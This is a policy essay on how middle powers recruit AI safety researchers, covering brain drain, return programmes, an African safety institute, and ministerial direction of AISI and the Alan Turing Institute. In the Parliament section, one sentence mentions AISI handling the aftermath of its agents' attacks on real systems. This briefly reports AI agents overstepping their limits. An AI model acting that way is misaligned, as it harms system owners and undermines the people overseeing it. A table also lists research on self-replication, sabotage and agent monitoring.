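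Of Canada's chairs who replied to ISED's second survey, 19% said their research had led to new companies, 18 in all. A professor who founds a company in Toronto still adds to the country's expertise and may employ former students. But the institutes told the government that inventions and the people behind them often leave Canada, partly because researchers get too little support to start companies there.

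For safety research, a good test is whether the government could call on a former employee in an emergency. Someone at a London non-profit could help test a dangerous model at short notice if AISI arranged access. Someone at a frontier developer knows more about the newest models, but has a conflict of interest when AISI tests that company's model or a competitor's. An institute could count its useful alumni by asking each of them, a year after leaving, where they live, whom they work for and whether they would come back for a few weeks.

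## Do the countries that researchers leave lose by it?

If a middle power such as Canada hires an alignment researcher from Kenya, Kenya loses one of very few, and the world has no more alignment researchers than before. This loss of trained people from a country or institution is called brain drain. But recruitment abroad can also add researchers, because people may train in a field in the hope of a job abroad and then stay at home.

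Whether a country loses when researchers leave depends partly on who is moving. Some researchers go from poorer countries to middle powers, some from one middle power to another, and some from universities to government institutes or companies.

### How the chance to leave can raise training

Suppose 50 people in a country train in a field when none of them can work abroad. A foreign government then starts hiring at much higher salaries, and 100 people train. The table shows what could happen next, including a case where the country's courses are full and no more people can train.

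| | People who train | People who leave | People who stay | Change for the country | Extra trained people in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chance to leave | 50 | 0 | 50 | — | — |
| Training doubles, 40 leave | 100 | 40 | 60 | +10 | +50 |
| Training doubles, 60 leave | 100 | 60 | 40 | −10 | +50 |
| Courses are full, 20 leave | 50 | 20 | 30 | −20 | 0 |

The country gains if the extra people who train outnumber those who leave, which economists call brain gain. If the number who train doubles from 50 to 100, the world gains 50 trained people, even if so many leave that the country ends up with fewer.

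The best evidence on this question comes from nursing. *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of how skilled emigration affects the countries people leave. Between 2000 and 2006, while the United States was offering more visas to foreign nurses, 26,835 Filipino nurses moved there and 113,775 new nurses qualified in the Philippines. Many of those new nurses would have trained anyway, so the totals don't prove a gain. But a study that isolated the effect of the sudden change in visas estimated that nine additional nurses qualified for each one who left, when one would have been enough to break even.

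Indian computing shows a similar pattern. When the US relaxed its limit on skilled-worker visas, more Indians learned computer science. A 10% rise in what Indians could earn in the US increased IT employment in India by 5.8%.

These gains depended on colleges that could expand and employers at home who could use the skills. Private colleges in the Philippines quickly added nursing courses, and nurses who didn't get visas could look for work in local hospitals, though some ended up in call centres. Batista and colleagues also warn that most of the research covers a few large middle-income countries, and that poorer or more fragile ones may do worse. They report that 91% of Ethiopian-born people with doctorates live abroad, though many presumably earned their doctorates abroad too. A country that lost its own PhD graduates at that rate would have to train about eleven for each one who stayed.

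AI safety only partly meets the first condition. Introductory courses can grow quickly. Two run by AI Safety South Africa, a non-profit in Cape Town, each had more than 100 participants, according to *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal on the charity funding site Manifund. Experienced supervisors are much scarcer. The lack of jobs is a bigger problem, because a newly trained alignment researcher in Kampala has almost nowhere local to work. If 60 people stay but only five find work in the field, the country gains much less than the table suggests.

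### Where AI safety trainees go

Many people enter the field through short fellowships. One of the largest, MATS, pairs fellows with experienced researchers for 12 weeks, either remotely or in Berkeley or London. It has trained 446 people and reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security.

An online analysis, *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, also found that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety, using 647 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS. The analysis calls the figure directional, because AI tools extracted some of the data and deciding who counted as working in AI safety required judgement. The profiles also came only from people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. The true share therefore depends heavily on the missing alumni. It would be between 27% and 40% if none of them worked in the field, though that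 is very unlikely.

Most of the alumni still in the field work for non-profits. Only 12.4% of all the fellows had done another of these fellowships before, so the programmes probably bring new people into AI safety, although nobody has measured how many would have joined anyway.

Neither 80% figure shows which countries the fellows came from or where they live now, so we can't tell how many left a poorer country, or whether any such country gained or lost. No one seems to have tracked the rejected applicants either, and they matter most to the brain-gain argument. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers. If even a tenth of the rejected applicants kept working on safety at home, they would outnumber the fellows.

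One African programme does list its fellows' countries. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (2026) describes a three-month research fellowship in Cape Town, run by AI Safety South Africa, on how AI systems interact with each other and with people. The programme accepted ten fellows, about one in a hundred applicants. They came from eight countries, of which only South Africa and Sudan are in Africa. A fellowship in Africa can help build a research community there, but it doesn't necessarily train many Africans.

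### What researchers in poorer countries lack

Okolo and Raji (2026) write in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that many universities in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania lack advanced computing equipment, up-to-date courses and specialised teachers. Foreign companies then offer better pay and resources to hire the people who do manage to train.

This list is useful, but it covers very different places. Okolo and Raji also note that Bangalore, São Paulo, Johannesburg and Lagos are becoming AI centres. India has many software engineers and a large technology industry, so it may be better able than most countries to keep people who learn about AI safety. Yet Batista and colleagues report that even there, 62% of the top 100 scorers in the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology are abroad.

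African researchers have described their own needs in more detail. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which they say makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated evaluations of frontier models. UKRI (2022) also describes a funding cycle in African science generally, in which researchers struggle with grant applications, win few and so have fewer projects to work on.

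Small groups are training people locally. AI Safety East Africa taught 40 people from six countries, and 22 finished, according to Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa*. Several of them started promising projects, but the group, which relies on volunteers, lacked the staff and money to take these further. This suggests East Africa already has more people who want to do safety research than it can support.

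In November 2024 a camp in South Africa introduced 24 people to AI safety. According to its report on Manifund, 15 of them arrived worried that they didn't know enough. Afterwards, a third of the participants applied for entry-level positions, including a fellowship at Anthropic, and a quarter worked on building the field locally, for example by founding university groups. The ILINA Program pays young African researchers a stipend of $12,000. As evidence of success, Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* cites the Africans ILINA has helped to join top fellowships and leading AI governance organisations.

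Those are good results for the people involved. But many of the best-known fellowships and employers are in rich countries, so a local group that places its graduates well may also be helping them leave.

### What returning scientists did for African colleagues

Researchers who leave can also come back. In *Bridging the Gap*, Fry (2022) studied African HIV researchers who trained in the US and returned to African institutions. According to Batista and colleagues, their colleagues who had never left published 12% more after a returnee arrived.

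Fry and Ganguli (2023), in *Return on Returns*, studied the same training programme but looked at a wider group of colleagues. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started the programme in 1988 to build research capacity in countries with severe AIDS epidemics. Fry and Ganguli compared scientists at institutions that gained a returnee with scientists who had similar careers at African institutions that didn't. The colleagues of returnees published 5.3% more, or about 0.039 extra papers each a year. Each returnee affected about 14 colleagues, so over five years the gain was:

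0.039 × 14 × 5 ≈ 2.7 papers

The colleagues also won more NIH grants and published more papers with foreign co-authors. Hardly any of them wrote papers with the returnees, so Fry and Ganguli think the returnees helped mainly by introducing colleagues to scientists in the US.

This is more encouraging than the mixed evidence from China. A returnee may matter more where few people have foreign contacts. Fry and Ganguli cite research on China which found that returnees' colleagues gained international co-authors only at lower-ranked institutions, because those at top institutions already had them.

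An African evaluator who returned after two years at AISI could have a similar effect by introducing colleagues to people who run tests and fund research. But the HIV researchers returned to institutions that already employed people in related fields. Even so, Fry and Ganguli had to leave 65 of 244 returnees out of their estimate because those returnees had no suitable colleagues to measure. Most returning AI safety researchers would probably have no such colleagues either.

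The NIH study also measures the benefit of researchers returning, not the net effect of their leaving. Fry and Ganguli found that 244 of 426 Africans who took long courses published at home afterwards. Some of the other 182 may have gone home to jobs in government or medicine, and some presumably stayed abroad.

### From one middle power to another

When Britain hires a safety researcher from Canada, the world gains a safety researcher only if Canada trains a replacement who would otherwise have done something else. If both governments raise their offers without training anyone new, they pay more for the same people.

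Studies of Europe suggest that rich countries can also lose from emigration, at least for a while. Batista and colleagues report that after countries in Eastern Europe joined the EU and skilled workers left, firms' labour costs rose by 7% and productivity fell by 6%, but these effects faded as firms adjusted. In Italy, a large rise (one standard deviation) in the emigration of young skilled people reduced the creation of new firms by 4.8%. But a 1% rise in emigration from European countries was followed by 0.64% more patent applications at home within two years, probably because emigrants passed on what they learned.

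AI safety teams are so small that these averages may not apply to them. A country with five safety researchers loses a fifth of its capacity when one of them joins AISI, while AISI grows by only about 1%. The remaining four may be unable to finish a project that depended on the fifth. Departures do less harm to a larger country. Most of Canada's recent research chairs, for example, came from the United States, which has far more scientists to replace them.

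A middle power can avoid most of this harm by hiring people who don't yet work on safety. If a machine-learning researcher moves from Toronto to London to start evaluating models, the world gains an evaluator, though Canada still loses a machine-learning researcher. The PIBBSS fellowship recruits from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy, so its fellows are more likely to be new to AI safety than people hired from another institute. Such recruits take longer to become useful, so a government in a hurry will be tempted to poach existing safety researchers instead.

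### From universities to institutes and companies

A professor who leaves a university for a government institute may stop training students. This loss doesn't show up in migration figures, because the professor stays in the country. Each of Canada's AI chairs supervises two or three graduates, so if a safety institute hired ten such professors full-time, their universities would need new supervisors for about 24 people.

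Ash and colleagues cite research by the economist Fabian Waldinger, who found that when Nazi Germany expelled Jewish scientists from its universities, their departments suffered for a long time afterwards. Losing one or two people to AISI is not comparable in scale, but a small department can still lose the whole subject if its only safety specialist leaves.

Researchers who leave still do some teaching in their new jobs. MATS, which uses mentors from AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. Each fellow gets a lot of attention, but 12 weeks with a mentor is no substitute for a doctorate. An institute could reduce the loss of teaching by hiring professors part-time and letting them keep their students. It could also fund university research, as AISI does, though a grant helps little if the person best able to use it has just left.

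The effect is harder to judge when researchers join companies. A researcher at Anthropic can run experiments that no university could, and may publish the results. But the researcher is no longer independent of a developer, so a country could gain safety research while losing the people who would check it.

### The proposed African AI Safety Institute

In August 2025 Segun and colleagues proposed an institute that would test AI models developed in Africa, study risks in the region, advise governments and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Kenya was then the only African member of the international network of safety institutes. Of the 41 African countries in a global index, it was also the only one with some AI safety activity in all three of government policy, government action and outside groups. The index recorded no activity in 30 of the countries.

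Segun and colleagues write that much of the existing work on AI safety in Africa comes from universities, civil society and experts living abroad. An institute could give some of the experts abroad a job to return to, and give newly trained people a reason to stay. It would address the shortage of jobs, which more training can't solve.

The proposal doesn't name a host, budget or staff size. Salaries for a small team would be fairly cheap, especially in Nairobi or Cape Town. African Union members may find it harder to agree on where the institute should be and who controls it. UKRI criticises foreign funders for tending to build new institutions on models they already know. Starting inside a university would probably be quicker, and the University of Cape Town already plans to expand its computing capacity for African safety research.

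A new institute should begin with work that others do badly. Segun and colleagues also want benchmarks in at least 25 African languages and an early-warning system for AI-generated disinformation. Both would be useful locally, and the benchmarks could give foreign developers a reason to cooperate.

### Which remedies have worked?

Return programmes have the best record. To encourage its trainees to go home, the NIH funded their first projects, used formal agreements and visa restrictions, and chose people who seemed likely to return. A 2002 survey found that over 80% had returned. Batista and colleagues also report that scientists on the US Fulbright programme, which requires fellows to go home, were cited 90% more in their home countries than a comparison group. These studies don't show which measures mattered. A government that wants to avoid coercion could start by funding returning researchers'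 first projects.

The NIH programme was also an example of training paid for by a richer country. Fry and Ganguli put the cost at about $80,000 per returnee and $9,195 per paper, counting six papers by the returnee and 2.7 by colleagues. That understates the cost of each extra paper, because some returnees would have published anyway. Counting only the colleagues' papers gives about $30,000 each. This rises to roughly $50,000 if the trainees who were not found publishing at home also cost $80,000 each. Even then, an extra paper cost much less than one from Canada's excellence chairs.

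A recruiting government could apply the same idea to AI safety. If it hired 40 people from a poorer country, that country would break even only if the government paid to train at least 40 others there and they stayed and found work. In 2024 AISI was a partner in a fellowship intended to train safety researchers from around the world, according to andpurpose.world's *Call for Grant Applications*. Such fellowships would help the countries of origin more if they also paid for researchers to work at home for a year or two afterwards.

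**Remote work** is cheaper and has at least been tried. Two of the 24 people at the South African camp later helped with AISI evaluations through a group in Cape Town, and a member of the team behind the Cape Town fellowship won an AISI grant for research on the science of evaluation. Remote work lets people earn foreign money and experience without moving. But a developer is unlikely to allow remote access to a confidential model, so these researchers would mostly work on released models.

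There is less evidence on **joint posts**, in which a researcher divides their time between two countries. The closest example is a project described by the Fogarty International Center, the part of the NIH that funds international training. The project, led by a US-based scientist, offers a New York University master's degree in bioethics to 24 people in Ghana and is helping the University of Ghana build its own programme. An AISI researcher could supervise students in Nairobi in a similar way, though it is hard to find the time on a 24-month contract.

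Shared regional institutes have no track record yet in AI safety. They make sense in principle, because a dozen countries with three researchers each could together staff one reasonably sized team. The host country would probably benefit most, so the others would want visiting posts and a say in the research.

### Should researchers have to stay?

Researchers don't belong to the country that trained them. Batista and colleagues conclude that emigrants gain the most from skilled migration. In one survey of top students from five countries, those who emigrated earned $35,000 to $79,000 more a year. A ban on emigrating would deny researchers that gain and might also discourage people from training. It would be fairer to ask recruiting governments to compensate the countries they recruit from for part of the loss.

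Some safety research also can't be done everywhere. An evaluator who stays in Lusaka will probably never test an unreleased model, and may have no colleague who can spot a mistake in an experiment. The same person could do much more at AISI, and some of the benefit would return to Zambia. If an African researcher in London finds a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, the model becomes safer for users in Africa too. This is an important difference from nursing, since a Filipino nurse in Ohio doesn't treat patients in Manila.

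Safety research done abroad helps a researcher's home country only with flaws the two places share. Joint tests by AI safety institutes found that safeguards vary by language, so a fix that works in English may fail in Kiswahili, and a team in London may never notice. Countries of origin therefore have the most to lose when the people who leave could have tested models in local languages and advised their own governments. Recruiting governments could do the most good by funding this work in the countries of origin and offering posts abroad mainly for work that needs restricted models.

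## Who sets the research agenda when the state pays?

A government that pays for research usually chooses its broad topics, and taxpayers could fairly complain if it didn't. This is awkward in AI safety, because an institute may have to report that a model the government uses, or a company it is trying to attract, is dangerous. Recruiting good scientists helps little if ministers can steer them away from such results.

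### Direction or politicisation?

Democratic direction means that an elected government openly chooses broad subjects and budgets and answers for the choice, whereas politicisation means choosing or suppressing topics or findings for political convenience. Either can end with a cancelled project, so outsiders have to look at how the decision was made to tell them apart.

| | Evidence of ordinary direction | Evidence of politicisation |
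|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ministers choose the subject before work starts | Officials stop the work once they can guess the results |
| Reasons | The government publishes them and applies them consistently | It gives none, or applies them only to awkward projects |
| Results | Researchers publish whatever they find | Officials edit, delay or bury findings that embarrass the government or a favoured company |
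| Staff | Managers judge scientists on their work | Scientists lose their posts after unwelcome findings |

The best evidence of politicisation is usually private, such as an email asking for changes to a draft. Politicisation is even harder to detect when a government never funds an awkward subject, because there is no suppressed paper to leak. Comparing an institute's remit with its publications can at least show which subjects are missing.

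### From Safety to Security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its work "won't change", but the government also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias had been part of its remit from the start. In 2023 DSIT planned for it to test models for biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and suggested that it might build tools to search training data for bias.

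The table compares that remit with the work covered in *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's list of its posts since February 2024.

| Subject | 2023 remit | Posts before the renaming | Posts since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Included | None specifically on it | None specifically on it |
| Influence on people | Included | Whether people want human-like AI | Persuasion, advice to voters, flattery by chatbots |
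| Loss of control | Included | Methods for arguing that a system is safe | Self-replication, sabotage, monitoring of agents, alignment grants |
| Cyber attacks and weapons | Included | Tests of leading models | More tests, including attacks with many steps |
| Fraud and other crime | Mainly cybercrime | None specifically on it | Fraud, child sexual abuse material |

The government therefore seems to have dropped a planned line of work more than an active one, though short summaries can leave out smaller projects. Research on AI's social effects grew. AISI labels one post from before the renaming and four from after it as research on human influence. The later period is longer and AISI had more staff by then, but the new name didn't end this research.

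Alignment research also continued. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published that May, included autonomous systems, human influence and society's resilience among its six areas of risk. The main addition was crime, and Kyle set up a team to work on it with the Home Office.

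Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" by the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* interpreted AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence. AISI's posts since then have mostly been about finding dangers, not supplying the armed forces. But AISI says it can't publish all its methods and objectives because its work is too sensitive, so outsiders can't be sure the posts reflect everything it does.

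On the public evidence, the renaming was ordinary direction. Kyle announced it openly, explained it to a committee of MPs, named the subject he was dropping and said which programmes would cover it. As he described them, those programmes support fairer and more responsible uses of AI, which is different from testing unreleased models for bias. He also gave little justification for the change, writing that it matched "public expectations" of such a body without citing evidence of what the public expected.

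A possible conflict of interest is more worrying. On the day of the renaming, Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic to use AI in public services and help the economy grow. The same minister was therefore responsible both for attracting Anthropic and for the institute that tests its models. AISI has since published damaging findings about an Anthropic model, but a more timid institute might not have.

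The AI Security Institute (AISI) is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. This should make it easier for AISI to get warnings to the centre of government, and for the government to give AISI instructions.

### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a charity. UnHerd (2025) points out that ministers don't choose its chief executive or set its strategy. Its main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), holds most of that power.

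Kyle used the Turing's funding as leverage instead. In July 2025 he wrote to its chair, Douglas Gurr, asking the institute to prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning AI that Britain can build and control itself. He acknowledged that the Turing was independent but pointed to its "reliance on public funding", according to *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025). The Turing had secured £100 million over five years in 2024, and Kyle raised the possibility of reviewing its longer-term funding as early as 2026. He also asked for leaders with a relevant background. In return, he promised to maintain research funding from defence and national security for three years.

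A few days later an MP asked about the change, and Clark (2025), a junior minister in Kyle's department, replied in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* that the Turing was "an independent organisation" and was handling the realignment internally. This was formally correct, but an institute that depends on public money can't easily refuse the minister responsible for science.

The Alan Turing Institute agreed in August to "step up" its defence work, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). Its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation on 4 September. By October, three senior directors and the chief technology officer had also left, according to the BBC's *Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'*.

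Most of the project cuts linked to Peter Kyle's letter to the Alan Turing Institute were probably already planned. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* links the letter to the closure, completion or spinning out of 78 projects. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that in April, three months before the letter, the institute's chief scientist had said it would keep only 22 of its 104 projects, a reduction of 82.

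The Turing's other troubles were also older. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) describes an independent review that found value in the institute's research but concluded that its governance was holding it back. At the end of 2024, 93 staff signed a letter expressing no confidence in its leaders. Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reports that whistleblowers later complained to the charity regulator, the Charity Commission, alleging misuse of public money and a toxic culture, and that the Commission opened a compliance case. Gurr told the BBC that an outside investigation, by a firm he didn't name, had found "no substance" in the claims.

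Kyle's letter had a clearer effect on what the Turing did next. The institute started a programme to defend energy, transport and utilities against cyber attacks, and commissioned a former air force commodore to advise on its defence work. Health and environmental research continued, including projects on weather forecasting and the human heart. But staff heard that such work might need non-government funding, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025).

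The UK government argued that the Alan Turing Institute had too many projects and owed taxpayers better value. It had promised to raise military spending and also wanted more AI research for defence. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, accepted that some defence work was reasonable but called the near-exclusive focus on it "a perversion" of the institute's original mission. He wanted the institute to advise the government on ethics and regulation.

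His objection matters because the Turing's leaders allegedly told staff that ministers had no interest in research on digital society and policy. Researchers in that field were among the most likely to criticise the government's own use of AI. If ministers had asked the Turing to drop the subject for that reason, that would have been politicisation. But the allegation is about what managers said, and no public evidence shows that ministers made such a request.

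In April 2026 a review for UKRI, the government research funder that includes EPSRC, found scientific excellence at the Alan Turing Institute but judged its value for money "not yet satisfactory" (UKRI, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*). The panel recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. By November a follow-up had found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026).

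Kyle got most of what he wanted, even though he left the science job two months after writing his letter. UKRI's panel gave his decision some support, but only after he had announced it. The panel also told the Turing to bring back external scientific advice. External advisers could have judged whether the new direction made scientific sense, and made it easier for the Turing to argue with a minister.

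Most of this looks like heavy-handed direction of a badly run institute rather than suppression of findings. It would still worry recruits, because a scientist who moved to London in 2024 to study AI and health would have seen the subject lose its equal standing within about a year.

### The American institute changed too

Researchers wouldn't necessarily find a steadier agenda in the United States. In June 2025, less than four months after Kyle's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept the job of testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

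The change is visible in CAISI's work with AISI. In late 2024 they jointly tested American models, but in July 2026 they published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. The finding may well be right, and AISI's involvement makes it more credible. But CAISI now has a duty to defend American technology abroad, so it has a stake in comparisons with Chinese rivals.

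American political decisions can also directly affect a foreign institute, as happened when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI. A middle power that builds its programme around a partnership with Washington would be exposed to policy changes by both governments.

### Parliament's complaint about AISI

An institute can also be too independent of the people meant to scrutinise it. On 7 September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the committee was struggling to arrange a meeting. Byrne said the committee had asked in July, but AISI didn't respond properly until that week and then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess, when members were unavailable (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He called the meeting central to an inquiry into AI, business and the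 workforce, and demanded a reply by 15 September.

Two months is a long time for a publicly funded body to keep MPs waiting, especially during an inquiry into its own subject. The delay isn't evidence that AISI was hiding anything. De Zoete had started only in August, and AISI was dealing with the aftermath of its agents' attacks on real systems.

Even a prompt committee meeting might not reveal political interference. Under the government's rules for civil servants, officials who appear before a committee speak on behalf of their ministers, so an AISI scientist couldn't easily tell MPs that a minister had blocked a study. AISI also has no separate legal duty to report to Parliament because it has no statute of its own. A law could create that duty and give the director the right to answer questions about research in their own name.

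### When governments suspect their recruits

A government can also influence research by making scientists afraid of certain contacts. In November 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. Prosecutors also used it against academics they accused of hiding Chinese jobs or grants, including places on the Thousand Talents plan. The NIH ran separate inquiries through universities. *Pall of suspicion* (Mervis, *Science*, 2023) reported that the NIH had questioned universities about 246 scientists, of whom 103 lost their jobs.

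Some scientists had hidden their links to China. In 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to investigators about his part in China's Thousand Talents plan. But prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022, and the Justice Department ended its China Initiative the next month. Officials conceded that the initiative had created a perception of bias against people of Chinese descent.

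*The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measured the wider effect of the NIH inquiries using publications by more than 113,000 American scientists. After the inquiries began, scientists who had worked with co-authors in China became less productive relative to those who had worked with co-authors in other countries, especially in fields that had relied more on NIH money and Chinese collaboration. The loss went well beyond the few hundred scientists under investigation, but the inquiries may not explain the whole drop, because the pandemic disrupted work with China in the same period.

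Fear also made people think about moving. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The most worried researchers may have been the most likely to reply, and many people who consider leaving never go. But the study also found that departures rose after 2018. Lieber himself took a post in Shenzhen in 2025. The campaign, which was partly about Chinese recruitment, probably helped China recruit researchers.

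Middle powers that hire from abroad could make the same mistake. A safety institute needs to know whether a foreign government or an AI company is paying its staff, so it could ask every recruit to declare outside jobs, grants and shares before starting. It could also publish the rules so that nobody first learns of them during an investigation. Treating past work with a Chinese co-author as a warning sign would be much less useful. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and an institute would understand them better if its researchers could talk to the people who built them.

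### What could protect researchers?

Many countries put a research council between ministers and scientists. British law recognises the Haldane principle, under which ministers set overall budgets but leave experts to judge individual proposals. This makes it hard for a minister to reject a particular study. The principle offers less protection when ministers put pressure on a whole institute, as the Alan Turing Institute found, because the council itself depends on government money.

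Ministers can also redirect the council itself. UKRI suspended several major grant schemes while reorganising its £8 billion annual budget around national priorities and growth, according to the University of Cambridge's *UKRI overhauls funding model*. It now divides its money into four "buckets", as Research Agenda's *UKRI, transformed* (2026) calls them. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one supporter argued that this makes spending clearer, because several councils had each been funding AI separately. That is a good argument on grounds of accountability, but the change also leaves a safety researcher whose topic falls out of favour with fewer other places to apply.

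A fixed budget over several years lets a team finish work that a new minister dislikes. The Turing's five-year, £100 million budget should have done this, but Kyle could still threaten the funding that would follow. If the Turing had spent the money evenly, it would have had about £60 million left after two years, which is enough to keep operating but not enough to ignore the next settlement. A contract with a long notice period would help more than a ministerial promise. But it would protect a failing institute just as well, and the reviews of the Turing suggest that some institutes do need to change.

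A right to publish deals with the worst kind of interference. An institute could let researchers release any result after, say, 30 days, unless a named official objected on specific grounds of security or confidentiality. It could give a committee of MPs a private list of what it had withheld. British law already protects some official analysis by giving the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's economic forecasts, complete discretion over how it does its job.

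Any right for AISI to publish its research would need exceptions for weapons research and developers' secrets, and officials could interpret both too broadly. Such a right also wouldn't help research that nobody has funded. It would have protected a finished AISI study of bias, but not a plan to do one.

Funding from several countries makes it harder for one minister to change the agenda. AISI's Alignment Project offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million to researchers anywhere in the world, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*. But AISI runs the project, and Canada's contribution is only about 2% of the £27 million total, so Canada would have little influence if Britain changed its priorities. A jointly controlled fund would need a shared board and rules for what happens when a member leaves, and would probably take longer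 to make decisions.

Philanthropists can fund subjects that governments avoid. A donor could have paid for the bias research that Kyle dropped, and the Turing hoped that outside money would keep some of its health work going. But donors can also change their minds, and voters and parliamentary committees can't make them explain why. AI safety relies on a small group of funders, so researchers working on a theory of risk that those funders find unconvincing may struggle to get money anywhere. Some funders also have interests of their own. Jaan Tallinn, an early donor to LawZero, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. That doesn't make his grants suspect, but a non-profit that tests Anthropic's models should disclose funding from an Anthropic investor.

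AI companies have influence over almost all of these bodies. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the first backers of the Alignment Project, which also offered its researchers cloud credits and venture capital. Companies can be useful partners, and by May 2026 AISI had publicised agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the voice company ElevenLabs. But a researcher who depends on a developer's money, computing power and unreleased models has reason to avoid upsetting it. An institute could reduce this risk by refusing company money for evaluations and paying for its own computing, but it would still need developers to share their models.
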